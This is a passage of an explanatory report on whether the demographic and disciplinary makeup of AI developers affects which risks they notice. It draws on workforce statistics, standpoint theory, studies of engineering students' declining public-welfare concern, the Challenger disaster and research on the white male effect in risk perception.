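# How the makeup of AI developers shapes which risks get noticed

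## The question, the workforce and the possible explanations

A fairly small group of people builds artificial intelligence (AI). Most are men, most trained in computing, mathematics or engineering, and nearly all chose the field. For about a decade, researchers and critics of the technology industry have argued that the group's makeup affects which dangers the industry notices. Makeup here means the mix of gender, ethnicity, nationality, discipline, personality and values. The argument concerns AI developers, the people who build AI models or products, rather than those who study AI's risks.

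The claim comes in two opposing versions. One is that developers overlook social harms, such as discrimination, because few of them are exposed to those harms. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) hold this view in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, where they write that unrepresentative workforces produce poorer services, and models that capture fewer perspectives. Their examples include gender stereotypes about occupations in language models and image systems that work badly for disabled people. These examples show that the harms exist, but not whether a different team would have caught them. Their survey of 1,260 AI professionals covers how people fare at work, not what they notice.

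The other version is that developers overrate extreme risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, because they overrate intelligence. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and critic of the industry, argued in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that intelligence alone gives much less power over the world than stories of AI takeover require. He gave the example that Einstein could not have reasoned an unwilling cat into its carrier. He also thought such stories appeal especially to clever, technically minded people.

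Both versions could be true of the same group, but they need different evidence. Researchers can check what developers missed against social harms that have already happened. The claim about intelligence also assumes that the extreme risks are smaller than developers think, and experts disagree about how large they are. If the risks turn out to be large, the same preoccupation with intelligence would help explain why some developers saw them early.

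### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

How narrow the group looks depends on who counts as a member. In the strictest recent count, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026, or 0.3% of the employed workforce. CSET's earlier definition, which included whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. Rathinam and Kinoshita inferred the new figure from job advertisements. They trained a classifier to recognise advertisements for AI development, calculated the share of each occupation's advertisements that qualified, and applied that share to the number of people in the occupation. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether advertisements for AI jobs reflect the people who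 hold them. Their estimate has no breakdown by gender or ethnicity, so every demographic figure below describes a different population.

Sources on gender cover several such populations. LinkedIn counted new hires from its members' profiles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reported the American results, and CIO Dive added the figures for executives. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts "authors and inventors", whom the data firm Zeki identified from their research, datasets or models. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, sorts 1.6 million public professional profiles into three tiers and gives women's share of each. The bottom tier holds people who know about AI or work near it, the middle tier software and data professionals, and the top tier people who work directly with deep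 learning, the technique behind current AI models. The broadest American figure, which WomenTech Network lists, covers everyone on LinkedIn who qualifies as an AI professional.

| Women's share | Population | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | US, 2025 | WomenTech Network |
| 27.7% | AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 26% | New hires into AI roles | US, 2025 | Axios |
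| 13% | Top executives in AI leadership roles at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | CIO Dive |
| 36.7% | People who know about AI or work near it | EU average, 2025 | Interface |
| 24.9% | Software and data professionals | EU average, 2025 | Interface |
| 20.9% | AI researchers and engineers | EU average, 2025 | Interface |

In the European figures, the share of women falls as the count narrows to the people who build models. The 20.9% figure is probably the best match for AI developers as defined here, at least in Europe. It is somewhat noisy because Interface inferred gender from first names and used a language model to sort the profiles. The model agreed with human classification on 80 of 100 test cases. Errors of that size matter more for a single country's figure than for the decline across the tiers.

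Women's share of the AI workforce shows little sign of change. Stanford HAI found the ratio of men to women flat since 2010 in almost every country it covers. In 2025, women's share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. In Germany, the share of women among AI researchers and engineers fell from 21.4% to 19.3% between April 2024 and September 2025, according to Interface. The same report cites a more hopeful estimate from the International Labour Organization, which covers a broader workforce and put women at about 30% in 2022, up four percentage points from 2016.

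The figures for ethnicity are sparser and older, and come mostly from the United States. Context's *Tech's diversity crisis is baking bias into AI systems* cites a 2022 Georgetown analysis of census data in which Black workers held about 8% of technical AI jobs and Hispanic workers about 9%, though Hispanic workers held more than 18% of all American jobs. CSET's *The U.S. AI Workforce* reports that Black and Hispanic workers have a smaller share of every category of AI job than of the workforce as a whole. Both analyses predate the current AI boom. The Hub News' *AI Doesn't Speak for Everyone* reported that the Pew Research Center meant to publish results by ethnicity from its survey of AI experts for a 2025 report, but too few Black or Hispanic experts answered.

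Many AI developers in the United States are Asian or come from abroad, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are mostly white American men. Stanford HAI found that Asian students were over-represented among people who took AI-related software degrees in the United States in 2024, while white students were somewhat under-represented except at doctoral level. Two thirds of the master's graduates were not US residents. Interface estimates that 67% of top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign. People who trained in India make up 19% of the AI workforce in the US, up from 15.6% a year earlier, while the share who trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7%.

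We can learn little about China's own developers from these last figures, because Interface's data cover the country poorly and Stanford HAI's count of authors and inventors excludes it. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, half of the researchers presenting in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to data from *The Economist* in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the 356 people who wrote the main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never held a post or place at an institution outside China. Studies usually estimate nationality indirectly; the Carnegie Endowment (2025), like Interface, uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. The workforce is international, but one person's colleagues may not be.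 A DeepSeek engineer and an engineer in San Francisco both belong to a mostly male, technical group, but they may share few assumptions about government, privacy or the family.

Field of study is the hardest trait to measure. Stanford HAI tracks a list of "AI-relevant" degrees that the White House drew up in January 2025. The software degrees are artificial intelligence, programming and applied mathematics, and the hardware degrees are electrical engineering and some branches of physics. Women earned 27% of the software bachelor's degrees on that list in 2024 and 31% of the doctorates, although they earn nearly 60% of all American degrees. Counting technical degrees doesn't show how many developers studied something else. Job titles give indirect evidence. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the AI development job advertisements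 that Rathinam and Kinoshita identified. The workforce is also highly educated, since 42% of American AI authors and inventors have a doctorate and another 34% have a master's degree.

These figures cover hundreds of thousands of people, but a few companies build the most capable systems. Of 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and none of the counts above separates out the staff who built them. The counts also don't measure personality or values, and the claim about intelligence is about values.

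### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of harm that most members of a group miss and that outsiders or later events reveal. One engineer's oversight does not qualify, because colleagues may catch it. Neither does a harm that developers considered and judged to be small. A harm that no one foresaw would fit the definition, but it would not show that the group's makeup mattered, because a different group would have missed it too. Attributing a blind spot to the group's makeup requires finding other people who had similar information and noticed the harm.

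Overrating a danger is a different mistake. It can lead to a blind spot if it takes attention away from another danger that needed it, but a claim that this happened would require evidence.

People say "they overlooked it" about at least three different situations. Suppose a speech-recognition product fails for people who stutter. Perhaps nobody on the team thought of stuttering, so nobody tested for it. Perhaps someone did, but the team decided that the problem affected too few customers to take priority over background noise. Or perhaps the team knew about the problem and agreed that it was serious, but released the product anyway because the launch date was fixed. Customers who stutter have the same bad experience in all three cases, but the team had a blind spot only in the first. A colleague who stutters might well have thought to test for stuttering, and might also have persuaded the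 team to give the problem higher priority. It is much less clear that the same colleague could have delayed the launch.

The distinction also limits what each research method can show. A questionnaire that asks people to rate twenty listed risks measures how they rank risks, because they don't have to notice the risks themselves. Open questions, such as "What could go wrong with this system?", come closer to measuring what people notice. Company records and released products show what people did, but not whether inaction came from ignorance, indifference or pressure.

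### Four explanations

If developers do miss certain harms more often than other people, there are four main possible explanations, which a thought experiment can separate. Suppose a laboratory replaced half of its engineers with people of a different gender, background and outlook, but changed nothing else, including the tasks, deadlines and bonuses. Would the new engineers notice different risks?

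**Selection** means that employers and schools choose people by degree, examination marks, coding tests and recommendations. These filters may screen out people who would have noticed other things. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives some idea of how much filtering happens before anyone starts work. If selection is the cause, newcomers whom the old filters would have rejected should notice different risks as soon as they start, and continue to do so. A laboratory that hired more women through the same filters would see a smaller effect, because those women would share whatever traits the filters reward.

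In **self-selection**, people choose an occupation that suits their interests and values. A person who finds systems more absorbing than people may drift towards programming without any gatekeeper being involved. Here too the newcomers should differ from the start, provided that they are people who would not otherwise have sought the job. Recruitment drives may not meet this condition, because women who choose AI may resemble the men who choose AI more closely than they resemble other women. A laboratory could then have more women on its staff and still have the same blind spots. Self-selection also continues after hiring, as people who dislike what they see leave.

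**Socialisation** is change in what people value or attend to, caused by training and work. Engineering courses may teach students to treat social questions as outside their field, and a team may teach its recruits which worries sound naive. If this explanation is right, the newcomers would notice different risks at first and then grow more like their colleagues. Evidence for it would be a gap between beginners and veterans that is not due only to dissenters leaving. Socialisation also complicates the experiment, because newcomers without technical training would need some before they could do the job, and that training might narrow their attention.

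The last explanation, the **role effect**, is that what people notice or act on depends on their job, their incentives and their place in the organisation, much more than on who they are. Engineers whose bonus depends on shipping a product look for what would stop it shipping. If other people took over their jobs with the same bonus, they should soon overlook the same harms. A more telling test would be to move the original engineers to a job where their task is to find harms, which they should then begin to do.

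The four explanations can operate together, and ordinary comparisons tend to mix them. For example, safety researchers and product engineers worry about different things, but they also chose different jobs, were selected in different ways, learned from different colleagues and are paid to notice different problems. A difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence for any single explanation. Stronger evidence would come from following the same people as they train or change jobs, or from randomly assigning different people to the same task.

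Which explanation is right matters in practice because it determines which changes would help. If the cause is selection, broader hiring helps. If it is self-selection, the job itself needs to change so that it attracts other kinds of people. If it is socialisation, the benefit of new recruits wears off. If it is the role, a company whose staff matched the general population in every respect could still miss the same harms until it changed what it rewards.

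### Why makeup might matter to knowledge

Philosophers of science have a general argument for expecting a group's makeup to matter, which is that criticism by others corrects individual error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that human faculties are fallible and that open discussion guards against opinions formed from a single point of view. Helen Longino gave the idea its modern form in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990).

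Longino argues that an observation supports a hypothesis only given certain background assumptions. A low overall error rate, for instance, is evidence that a system is safe only if we assume that the errors are not concentrated on a few people. When everyone in a community shares an assumption, nobody has a reason to state or question it, but someone who does not share it can question it. Longino therefore attributes objectivity to communities more than to individuals, and holds that it depends on criticism between people with different points of view. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* concludes that mixed communities are therefore better able to recognise and revise their assumptions. In statistical terms, similar people tend to make correlated errors, so adding another similar person corrects little.

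Longino did not think that diversity was enough. She set four conditions: the community needs recognised places for criticism, it must respond to the criticism, it needs shared standards for judging it, and its members must have roughly equal intellectual authority. A laboratory can have a varied staff and fail on most of these, so a head count can miss whether anyone listens. Abdulsalam and colleagues touched on this in their survey by asking whether "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others." Across the whole survey, under-represented groups reported worse experiences of work. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers recruited heavily through associations such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, whose members may be more alert to such problems.

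Standpoint theory makes a stronger claim, about who is likely to see what. Sandra Harding and other feminist thinkers developed it from the Marxist idea that workers can understand an economy in ways its owners do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes their main thesis as the view that some positions without social privilege can become good starting points for enquiry. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie writes that social location "systematically shapes and limits what we know", and that socially disadvantaged people may know some things better than advantaged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. For example, someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system knows something about appeals procedures that the system's designer may never have needed to learn.

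The main objection is that social position does not guarantee insight. In *Standpoint Theory*, Wylie and Sismondo report the objections that the theory must assume all women, or all members of any oppressed group, are essentially alike, and that it assumes they have superior understanding just because they belong to the group. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, agrees that such automatic insight is implausible, because it does not explain how social position produces knowledge or why some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideas that oppress them.

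Both Tilton and Wylie reply that standpoint theorists do not believe in automatic privilege. Wylie separates a social location, which a person has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how their location affects what they know. The reply is convincing, but it makes the theory harder to use as an argument about hiring. A woman who joins an AI company brings a social location with her. Whether she or the company makes use of it depends on what happens after she joins, and the role effect and socialisation could both prevent this.

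Standpoint theory concerns knowledge that comes from living under unequal power, so it supports the claim about social harms but is little help in judging whether developers overrate extreme risks. Longino's argument applies to any shared assumption, including the belief that intelligence is what matters most, so it supports bringing in critics from other disciplines at least as much as critics of another gender. Neither argument settles which differences between people matter for which risks. Wylie calls this an open question that must be answered separately for each field of enquiry, partly by observation.

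## What studies of engineers' training and work have found

Psychologists and sociologists have studied engineers for much longer than they have studied AI developers. Some looked at who chooses engineering, while others followed students through the degree or reconstructed decisions at work. Together, their studies might help distinguish between self-selection, socialisation and the role effect.

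### Who chooses engineering

*Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined the results of 47 interest inventories, which are questionnaires career counsellors use to ask people how much they would like various activities and occupations. The inventories had 503,188 respondents. On a scale from preferring to work with people to preferring to work with things, the average man was 0.93 standard deviations closer to the "things" end than the average woman, which is large for a psychological difference between the sexes. The gap in interest in engineering was 1.11 standard deviations, and only 13% of women were more interested in it than the average man. The gaps for science and mathematics were much smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation.

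Su and colleagues then calculated the ratio of women to men if engineers came only from the quarter of the population most interested in engineering. The result was about 20 women for every 100 men, which is close to the real ratio. The same calculation gave 60 women per 100 men in science and 64 in mathematics, but the real figures were about 40 in the physical sciences and 45 in mathematics. Interests could therefore explain most of the imbalance in engineering, but other factors must contribute in science and mathematics.

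The size of the gap between men's and women's interest in engineering depends partly on the questionnaire. Some designers removed questions that men and women answered very differently. The most strictly balanced questionnaires gave a gap of 0.58 for engineering, compared with 1.18 for the least balanced. Su and colleagues object that a balanced questionnaire may no longer measure the same thing, for instance if it keeps questions about outdoor work and drops those about machinery. They also report that interests are fairly stable between the ages of 12 and 40, so most engineers probably develop theirs before university, although parents and schools help form them.

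These inventories measure what people enjoy and include no questions about harm. Someone who would rather design a bridge than counsel a patient may still worry a great deal about whether the bridge is safe. The results are still relevant to hiring. *All STEM fields are not created equal* (Su and Rounds, 2015) describes 15 studies by other researchers, with 7,450 participants, in which interest in things and in people predicted who chose a technical or scientific degree. Once the researchers took those interests into account, a person's sex added nothing to the prediction. This fits the idea that women and men who choose technical fields have similar interests.

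The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog make the more contentious claim that engineering attracts people with a particular mindset. Their evidence, presented in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), is the education of violent extremists. Their two samples were 497 Islamist radicals from Muslim countries and 344 who were born or grew up in the West (Cherif 2016). They report that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had an engineering background. They found no engineers among left-wing extremists, many of whom had studied social science or the humanities.

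They offer two explanations. The first is that engineers in the Muslim world often had poor career prospects. The second, they argue, is that a mindset that seeks order and hierarchy is more common among engineers than among other people. The contrast between political movements best supports the second explanation, because left-wing groups should have attracted engineers too if extremist groups simply wanted people with technical skills.

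In a review of *Engineers of Jihad*, Crace (2017) objects that the book puts too much theoretical weight on one correlation and treats religion as mere context. He also finds "need for closure", the desire for firm answers, too vague to explain much. Another reviewer, in the *American Journal of Islam and Society*, leaves open whether engineering forms such traits or people already have them when they enter the field.

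A small difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference at the extremes, so engineers could be heavily over-represented among a few hundred radicals even if the typical engineer were almost indistinguishable from the typical lawyer. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might also avoid open-ended questions about a product's social effects, but data on what extremists studied cannot show whether this happens in ordinary engineering teams.

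### How students change during the degree

The sociologist Erin Cech, who has a degree in electrical engineering, studied what happens after people have chosen the field. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she surveyed 326 engineering students at four American colleges in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Those who took engineering jobs answered a third survey 18 months after graduation. More than half of the students were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The others attended the University of Massachusetts, Olin College (which specialises in engineering) and Smith College (a women's college). Women made up 47% of the sample, a far higher share than in the profession.

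Cech used four measures of concern for public welfare. For three of them, students rated from 1 to 5 how important each of these was to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, which she called social consciousness, combined students' ratings of how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in the community, promote racial understanding and help others in need.

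Scores on all four measures fell significantly, which means that the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be modest. Cech told the National Society of Professional Engineers that the extent of the fall surprised her (*Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). Scores from the third or fourth year give some idea of how much concern was left. The table gives the scores that Cech's regressions imply for a white man at MIT with an average family income, followed by the estimated differences for women and for the other colleges. Asterisks mark differences that are significant at the 5% level.

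| Measure | White man at MIT | Women | Smith | Olin | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.0 | +0.19 | +0.52* | +0.07 | +0.22 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 3.8 | +0.23 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 3.6 | +0.06 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Social consciousness | 2.5 | +0.29* | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.05 |

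Late in their degrees, students still thought ethical responsibilities mattered to a career. Women were clearly more concerned than men only on social consciousness, the one measure of personal values. Men and women did not differ significantly on the two questions most closely related to noticing a product's effects, which covered the consequences of technology and how people use machines.

The colleges differed even less, although two of them had set out to teach engineering in new ways. Only one of the twelve comparisons with MIT was significant, with Smith students rating ethical responsibilities about half a point higher. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the study, Cech's explanation is that even unconventional programmes need accreditation and recognition, which pushes them towards the usual model.

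Cech surveyed the same people more than once, and they had already chosen engineering when she first questioned them, so self-selection into the field cannot explain the fall. *Disengaging or Disappearing* raises the separate possibility that engineering loses its most socially motivated students. Such departures would leave a less concerned profession even if no individual changed, but they could not lower the scores of the students who stayed. Initial differences between students also partly persisted. Those who began a point higher than others on social consciousness were still about half a point higher later, and on the career questions they kept between a quarter and two fifths of their lead.

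The study provides much weaker evidence that engineering education caused the change. As IEEE Spectrum pointed out, Cech had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who might have lost just as much of their idealism by age 22. Cech replied that young adults may well grow more cynical in general, but that an engineering education that fails to counteract this is also a problem. That is a good argument for changing the curriculum, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

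The wording of the questions raises another doubt. Students who learn from internships that employers rarely reward attention to social consequences may rate it, perhaps correctly, as less important to "a successful career" without caring about it less. The fall in social consciousness counts against this reading, since those questions don't mention careers. Concern did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs, which both socialisation and the role effect would predict.

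### Depoliticisation

Cech's own explanation is mainly depoliticisation, her term for the belief that technical work can and should exclude social and political questions. In the NSPE interview, she said that lecturers set problems with little or no context and leave social questions to a separate ethics class, which might meet once a week for a semester. She said students gradually learn from this which questions belong to engineering. When she raised questions about access and equality in engineering classes as a student, her professor and classmates found them odd.

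She thinks two other beliefs reinforce this one. The first, technical/social dualism, is the belief that technical and social skills are separate and that technical skills are more valuable. The second, meritocratic ideology, is the belief that people succeed or fail according to their talent and effort. An engineer who believes that poor people are responsible for their poverty has little reason to ask how a design affects them.

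According to eCampus News (2014), Cech worries that students know about social problems but consider them irrelevant when they design something. That is a low priority rather than a blind spot, but it could lead to one if a team that doesn't see considering a product's users as part of its task also never tests the product on them.

Cech told NSPE about a laboratory where this seems to have happened. Its researchers were building face-recognition software to help autistic children learn what facial expressions mean. Some high-school students on a tour could not get it to work, and one of them correctly said that it didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to test the software on darker skin. The blind spot is clear, but the story is second-hand and does not separate the effect of depoliticisation from that of the laboratory's makeup. A Black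 engineer with an equally narrow training would probably have found the fault too, by trying the software.

The survey evidence for depoliticisation is indirect. None of the four measures covers whether technical work should exclude social questions, so depoliticisation is Cech's interpretation of the results. Students said their programmes put less weight on ethics, policy, the humanities and writing than on mathematics and science. Those who reported one point more emphasis on ethical and social issues early in the degree later scored between 0.26 and 0.35 points higher on the four measures. The programmes may have influenced them, but students who care about ethics may also be more likely to notice when a lecturer mentions it. The comparison between colleges somewhat supports the second explanation, because the colleges differed in emphasis but their students hardly differed in concern.

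### Training engineers to notice and act

Cech later worked with the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli to test whether education could reverse the trend. In *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) surveyed a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States and found that nearly a third had never been trained in their responsibilities to the public. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, report that among more than 500 engineers, those who had received such training as students were 30% more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Training in workplaces and professional societies made comparatively little difference.

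Unlike Cech's first study, this one asked about noticing directly. If the training caused the difference, universities can partly shape what engineers notice, whoever their students are. But the engineers reported both their training and their later behaviour in the same survey. Those who care about ethics may have chosen more classes on it, remembered them better and been more likely to describe a problem at work as an ethical one.

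In an earlier pilot, Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) gave 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas at random. Engineers who had received public welfare responsibility training in their engineering education were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, less uncomfortable about reporting it, and less likely to think colleagues would respect them less for doing so. The pilot has a similar limitation, because the researchers assigned the dilemmas at random but not the training.

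In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, Cech and Finelli (2025) also describe trying out their own course, which ran for seven weeks at the University of Michigan and was taken mostly by master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. The students compared technology companies' ethics statements with the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, discussed what stops engineers from raising concerns, wrote opinion articles about technologies that worried them, and planned how they would report wrongdoing. Afterwards they were significantly more likely to worry about how technology affects privacy and security. Several other answers moved in the intended direction, but those changes were not statistically significant.

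Only 16 students took the course, there was no control group, and the second survey was on the last day of class. Cech and Finelli suggest the results may understate the effect, because students who choose such a course probably care about the subject already. But the results could also overstate it, because these students may be the most willing to learn from the course or to give the answers their teachers hope for.

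The same project produced the evidence most directly about AI. Its researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering and asked about the dangers of AI, among other things. Most were deeply concerned about its ethical and social effects, but most also felt unprepared to deal with them at work. They reported that their courses often left out the ethics of AI or treated it as a "soft skill". The students showed awareness of these issues when an interviewer raised the subject, but they might not raise it themselves in a design meeting.

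Devoting an engineering programme to public welfare may not be enough either. Another group of researchers observed two such programmes and interviewed 26 students. The students struggled to justify non-technical work and to defend their identity as engineers while doing it. This is more direct evidence for depoliticisation than the 2014 survey, because it shows students encountering the belief that such work is not real engineering.

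### Engineers who saw the danger

The engineering profession has a safety tradition, so it would be incomplete to describe engineers simply as indifferent to public welfare. Engineering codes of ethics require members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. One code that Cech quotes also requires engineers to inform their employer or client of the consequences, and to notify the proper authority, when someone overrules their judgement and this endangers the public.

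The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the classic case of engineers who warned of a disaster but failed to stop it. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but gas had leaked past them on earlier flights. *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, recounts that six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

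Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the very low ones. This thousandfold difference between people working on the same machine suggests that their roles strongly affected how they judged the risk. The structure of the organisation then kept some of the engineers' knowledge from the people who needed it. The commission found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that those who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

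The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to confirm that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. After years in the archives, she concluded that they had followed the rules. In *Risk in the rules*, an interview with Davies (1996), she described the normalisation of deviance, in which behaviour that would alarm outsiders comes to seem normal to people inside an organisation. Each time the shuttle came home safely with damaged O-rings, the damage looked more like something the design could tolerate. Vaughan stresses that "engineers and managers together" came to accept it. The engineers who objected on the eve of the launch were disputing a judgement that their own profession had helped to form, and they lacked the data to overturn it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* that NASA officials said the engineers' case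 "didn't hold together".

Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes two further mechanisms. The first, which Vaughan calls the culture of production, is that tight schedules and scarce money made trade-offs between cost and safety a routine part of the job. The second, structural secrecy, is that the division of labour scattered information among many groups, so nobody had the whole picture. Both can occur without anyone being callous or especially narrow in outlook.

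Vaughan's account is compatible with makeup mattering in one respect. Engineers and managers who had worked on the same joints for years shared a view of the damage that, on Longino's argument, an outsider might have questioned. But the outsider would have needed to know a good deal of engineering. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that even the presidential commission had misunderstood NASA managers' technical language, and she herself spent years learning how the boosters worked. The pattern also recurred in 2003, when insulating foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth. Investigators reported findings similar to those on *Challenger*. The recurrence makes it harder to blame the particular people who worked on the shuttle in 1986.

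The case is less of a challenge to Cech than it may seem, because engineering degrees teach people to look for dangers like a leaking seal. Even if Boisjoly and his colleagues were excellent at predicting how a joint would fail, another engineer could still forget to check whose faces a camera recognises.

### From engineering to software and machine learning

Of the research on engineers, the findings about interests apply least well to AI developers. When Su and Rounds separated the technical fields, the gap between men's and women's interest was 0.83 standard deviations for engineering and 1.21 for mechanics and electronics, but only 0.38 for both computer science and mathematics. The computer science figure comes from a single sample of 2,250 Americans from 2002. If that figure is roughly right, the earlier calculation implies nearly 60 women in computing for every 100 men. Interface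 estimates that 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers in Europe are women, or about 26 for every 100 men. Interests alone would then leave much of the imbalance in AI unexplained, which makes selection and the working environment more plausible causes.

Cech's results apply most directly to developers who took engineering degrees at American colleges. A large share of AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees abroad, and others studied mathematics or physics, where students may never hear of a professional code. Cech told NSPE that her sample was too small to be conclusive. Another research team has planned a similar long-term survey at several California State University campuses, which mainly serve working-class students and students of colour. It would test whether the decline appears outside the mostly wealthy and white colleges that earlier research covered, although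 it too would follow only engineering students.

American law requires a licence for some engineering work, such as approving the design of a bridge, and an engineer who breaks the rules can lose it. Most people who write software or train AI models need no licence, so a developer who refuses to approve a release has less formal authority to cite. However, a code of ethics did not give the engineers at Thiokol the power to stop a launch.

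Vaughan's findings probably apply best to AI, because AI companies also have deadlines, divide work among specialist teams and release products with known faults. The drift she described might be harder to detect in AI, though. The shuttle's joints had a design specification, so every scorched O-ring was a recorded departure from what the engineers had intended. Developers of a language model seldom have such an exact description of correct behaviour, so a team can come to accept a fault without ever having recorded it as one.

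## How risk judgments differ between professions

The engineers and managers who worked on *Challenger* judged the same joints very differently, but a single accident involves few people. Surveys of risk perception measure such differences among many more. People rate hazards such as nuclear power, smoking and radon on a scale that might run from "almost no risk" to "high risk". Researchers then convert the answers to numbers and compare each group's average.

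Such ratings measure how seriously a group takes a danger, but not whether its members would have thought of it unprompted. They also don't show which group is right. A group may give a hazard a low rating because it has overlooked something or because it knows the hazard is small.

### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) described a pattern that researchers now call the white male effect. In a telephone survey, 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White men rated all 25 hazards significantly lower than white women did, and 20 of them significantly lower than non-white men did. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress.

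The last result counts against a biological explanation of the gap, because if biology made women more cautious than men, the difference should appear in every ethnic group. Flynn and colleagues therefore looked to social and political causes. But they had only 214 non-white respondents, too few to detect small differences reliably. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) reported a later survey that deliberately included more people from ethnic minorities. Non-white women gave higher ratings than non-white men for 10 of 19 hazards, although only two of those differences passed a stricter statistical test.

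Some white men contributed more to the effect than others. Flynn and colleagues set aside the white man with the lowest average rating, then the next lowest, and continued until the average of those who remained matched everyone else's. They had to set aside 246 of 616 men, or 40%. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) gives the figure for this earlier research as 30%, and many later writers have repeated it. Satterfield and colleagues followed the same procedure with their own respondents and got 48%.

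White men were much more likely than other respondents to score in the low range in the 1994 study, but about 15% of the white women and 11% of the non-white respondents did too. The low-scoring white men should therefore not be seen as a separate type. Removing enough low scorers from any group will also raise its average to match another group's.

The 246 men were also better educated than the other respondents (43% had a degree, compared with 26%), richer and more conservative. More of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, operate and regulate nuclear power plants (63%, compared with 40%). Half of them opposed letting local residents close a nuclear plant that the residents thought was badly run, twice the share among the others. AI developers are highly educated too, but we can't infer from that alone whether they share these men's politics or trust in experts.

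### Vulnerability and worldview

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it", but could not test this with their data. Gender and race still predicted risk ratings after the researchers controlled for income, education, political orientation and several other characteristics, so something else had to explain the remaining difference.

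Satterfield and colleagues tested whether people who feel vulnerable see more danger. They asked 1,192 Americans, among other things, whether they often felt discriminated against, how much control they had over risks to their health, how good their medical care was, and whether minority communities had to live with more than their share of pollution. People who felt vulnerable and saw this kind of injustice rated hazards as riskier. White men who scored high on both measures rated hazards much as everyone else did, but there were only 34 of them.

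Feelings of vulnerability and injustice explained more of the racial gap than of the gender gap. When Satterfield and colleagues included measures of both, the link between race and risk ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.10, where zero means no relationship, while the link with gender fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. Gender and race together accounted for about 13% of the variation between individuals, and adding the two measures raised this to 23%. Average differences between large groups are therefore a poor guide to the ratings of one person or a team of five. Finucane and colleagues used the same survey as Satterfield and colleagues, so the two sets of results count as only one replication of the 1994 study.

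A rival explanation is that white men's low ratings come from their worldview. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on 1,800 people in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They classified worldviews on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, the view that rank and social roles should decide who gets what, to equality. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves, to solidarity, the view that they should depend on one another.

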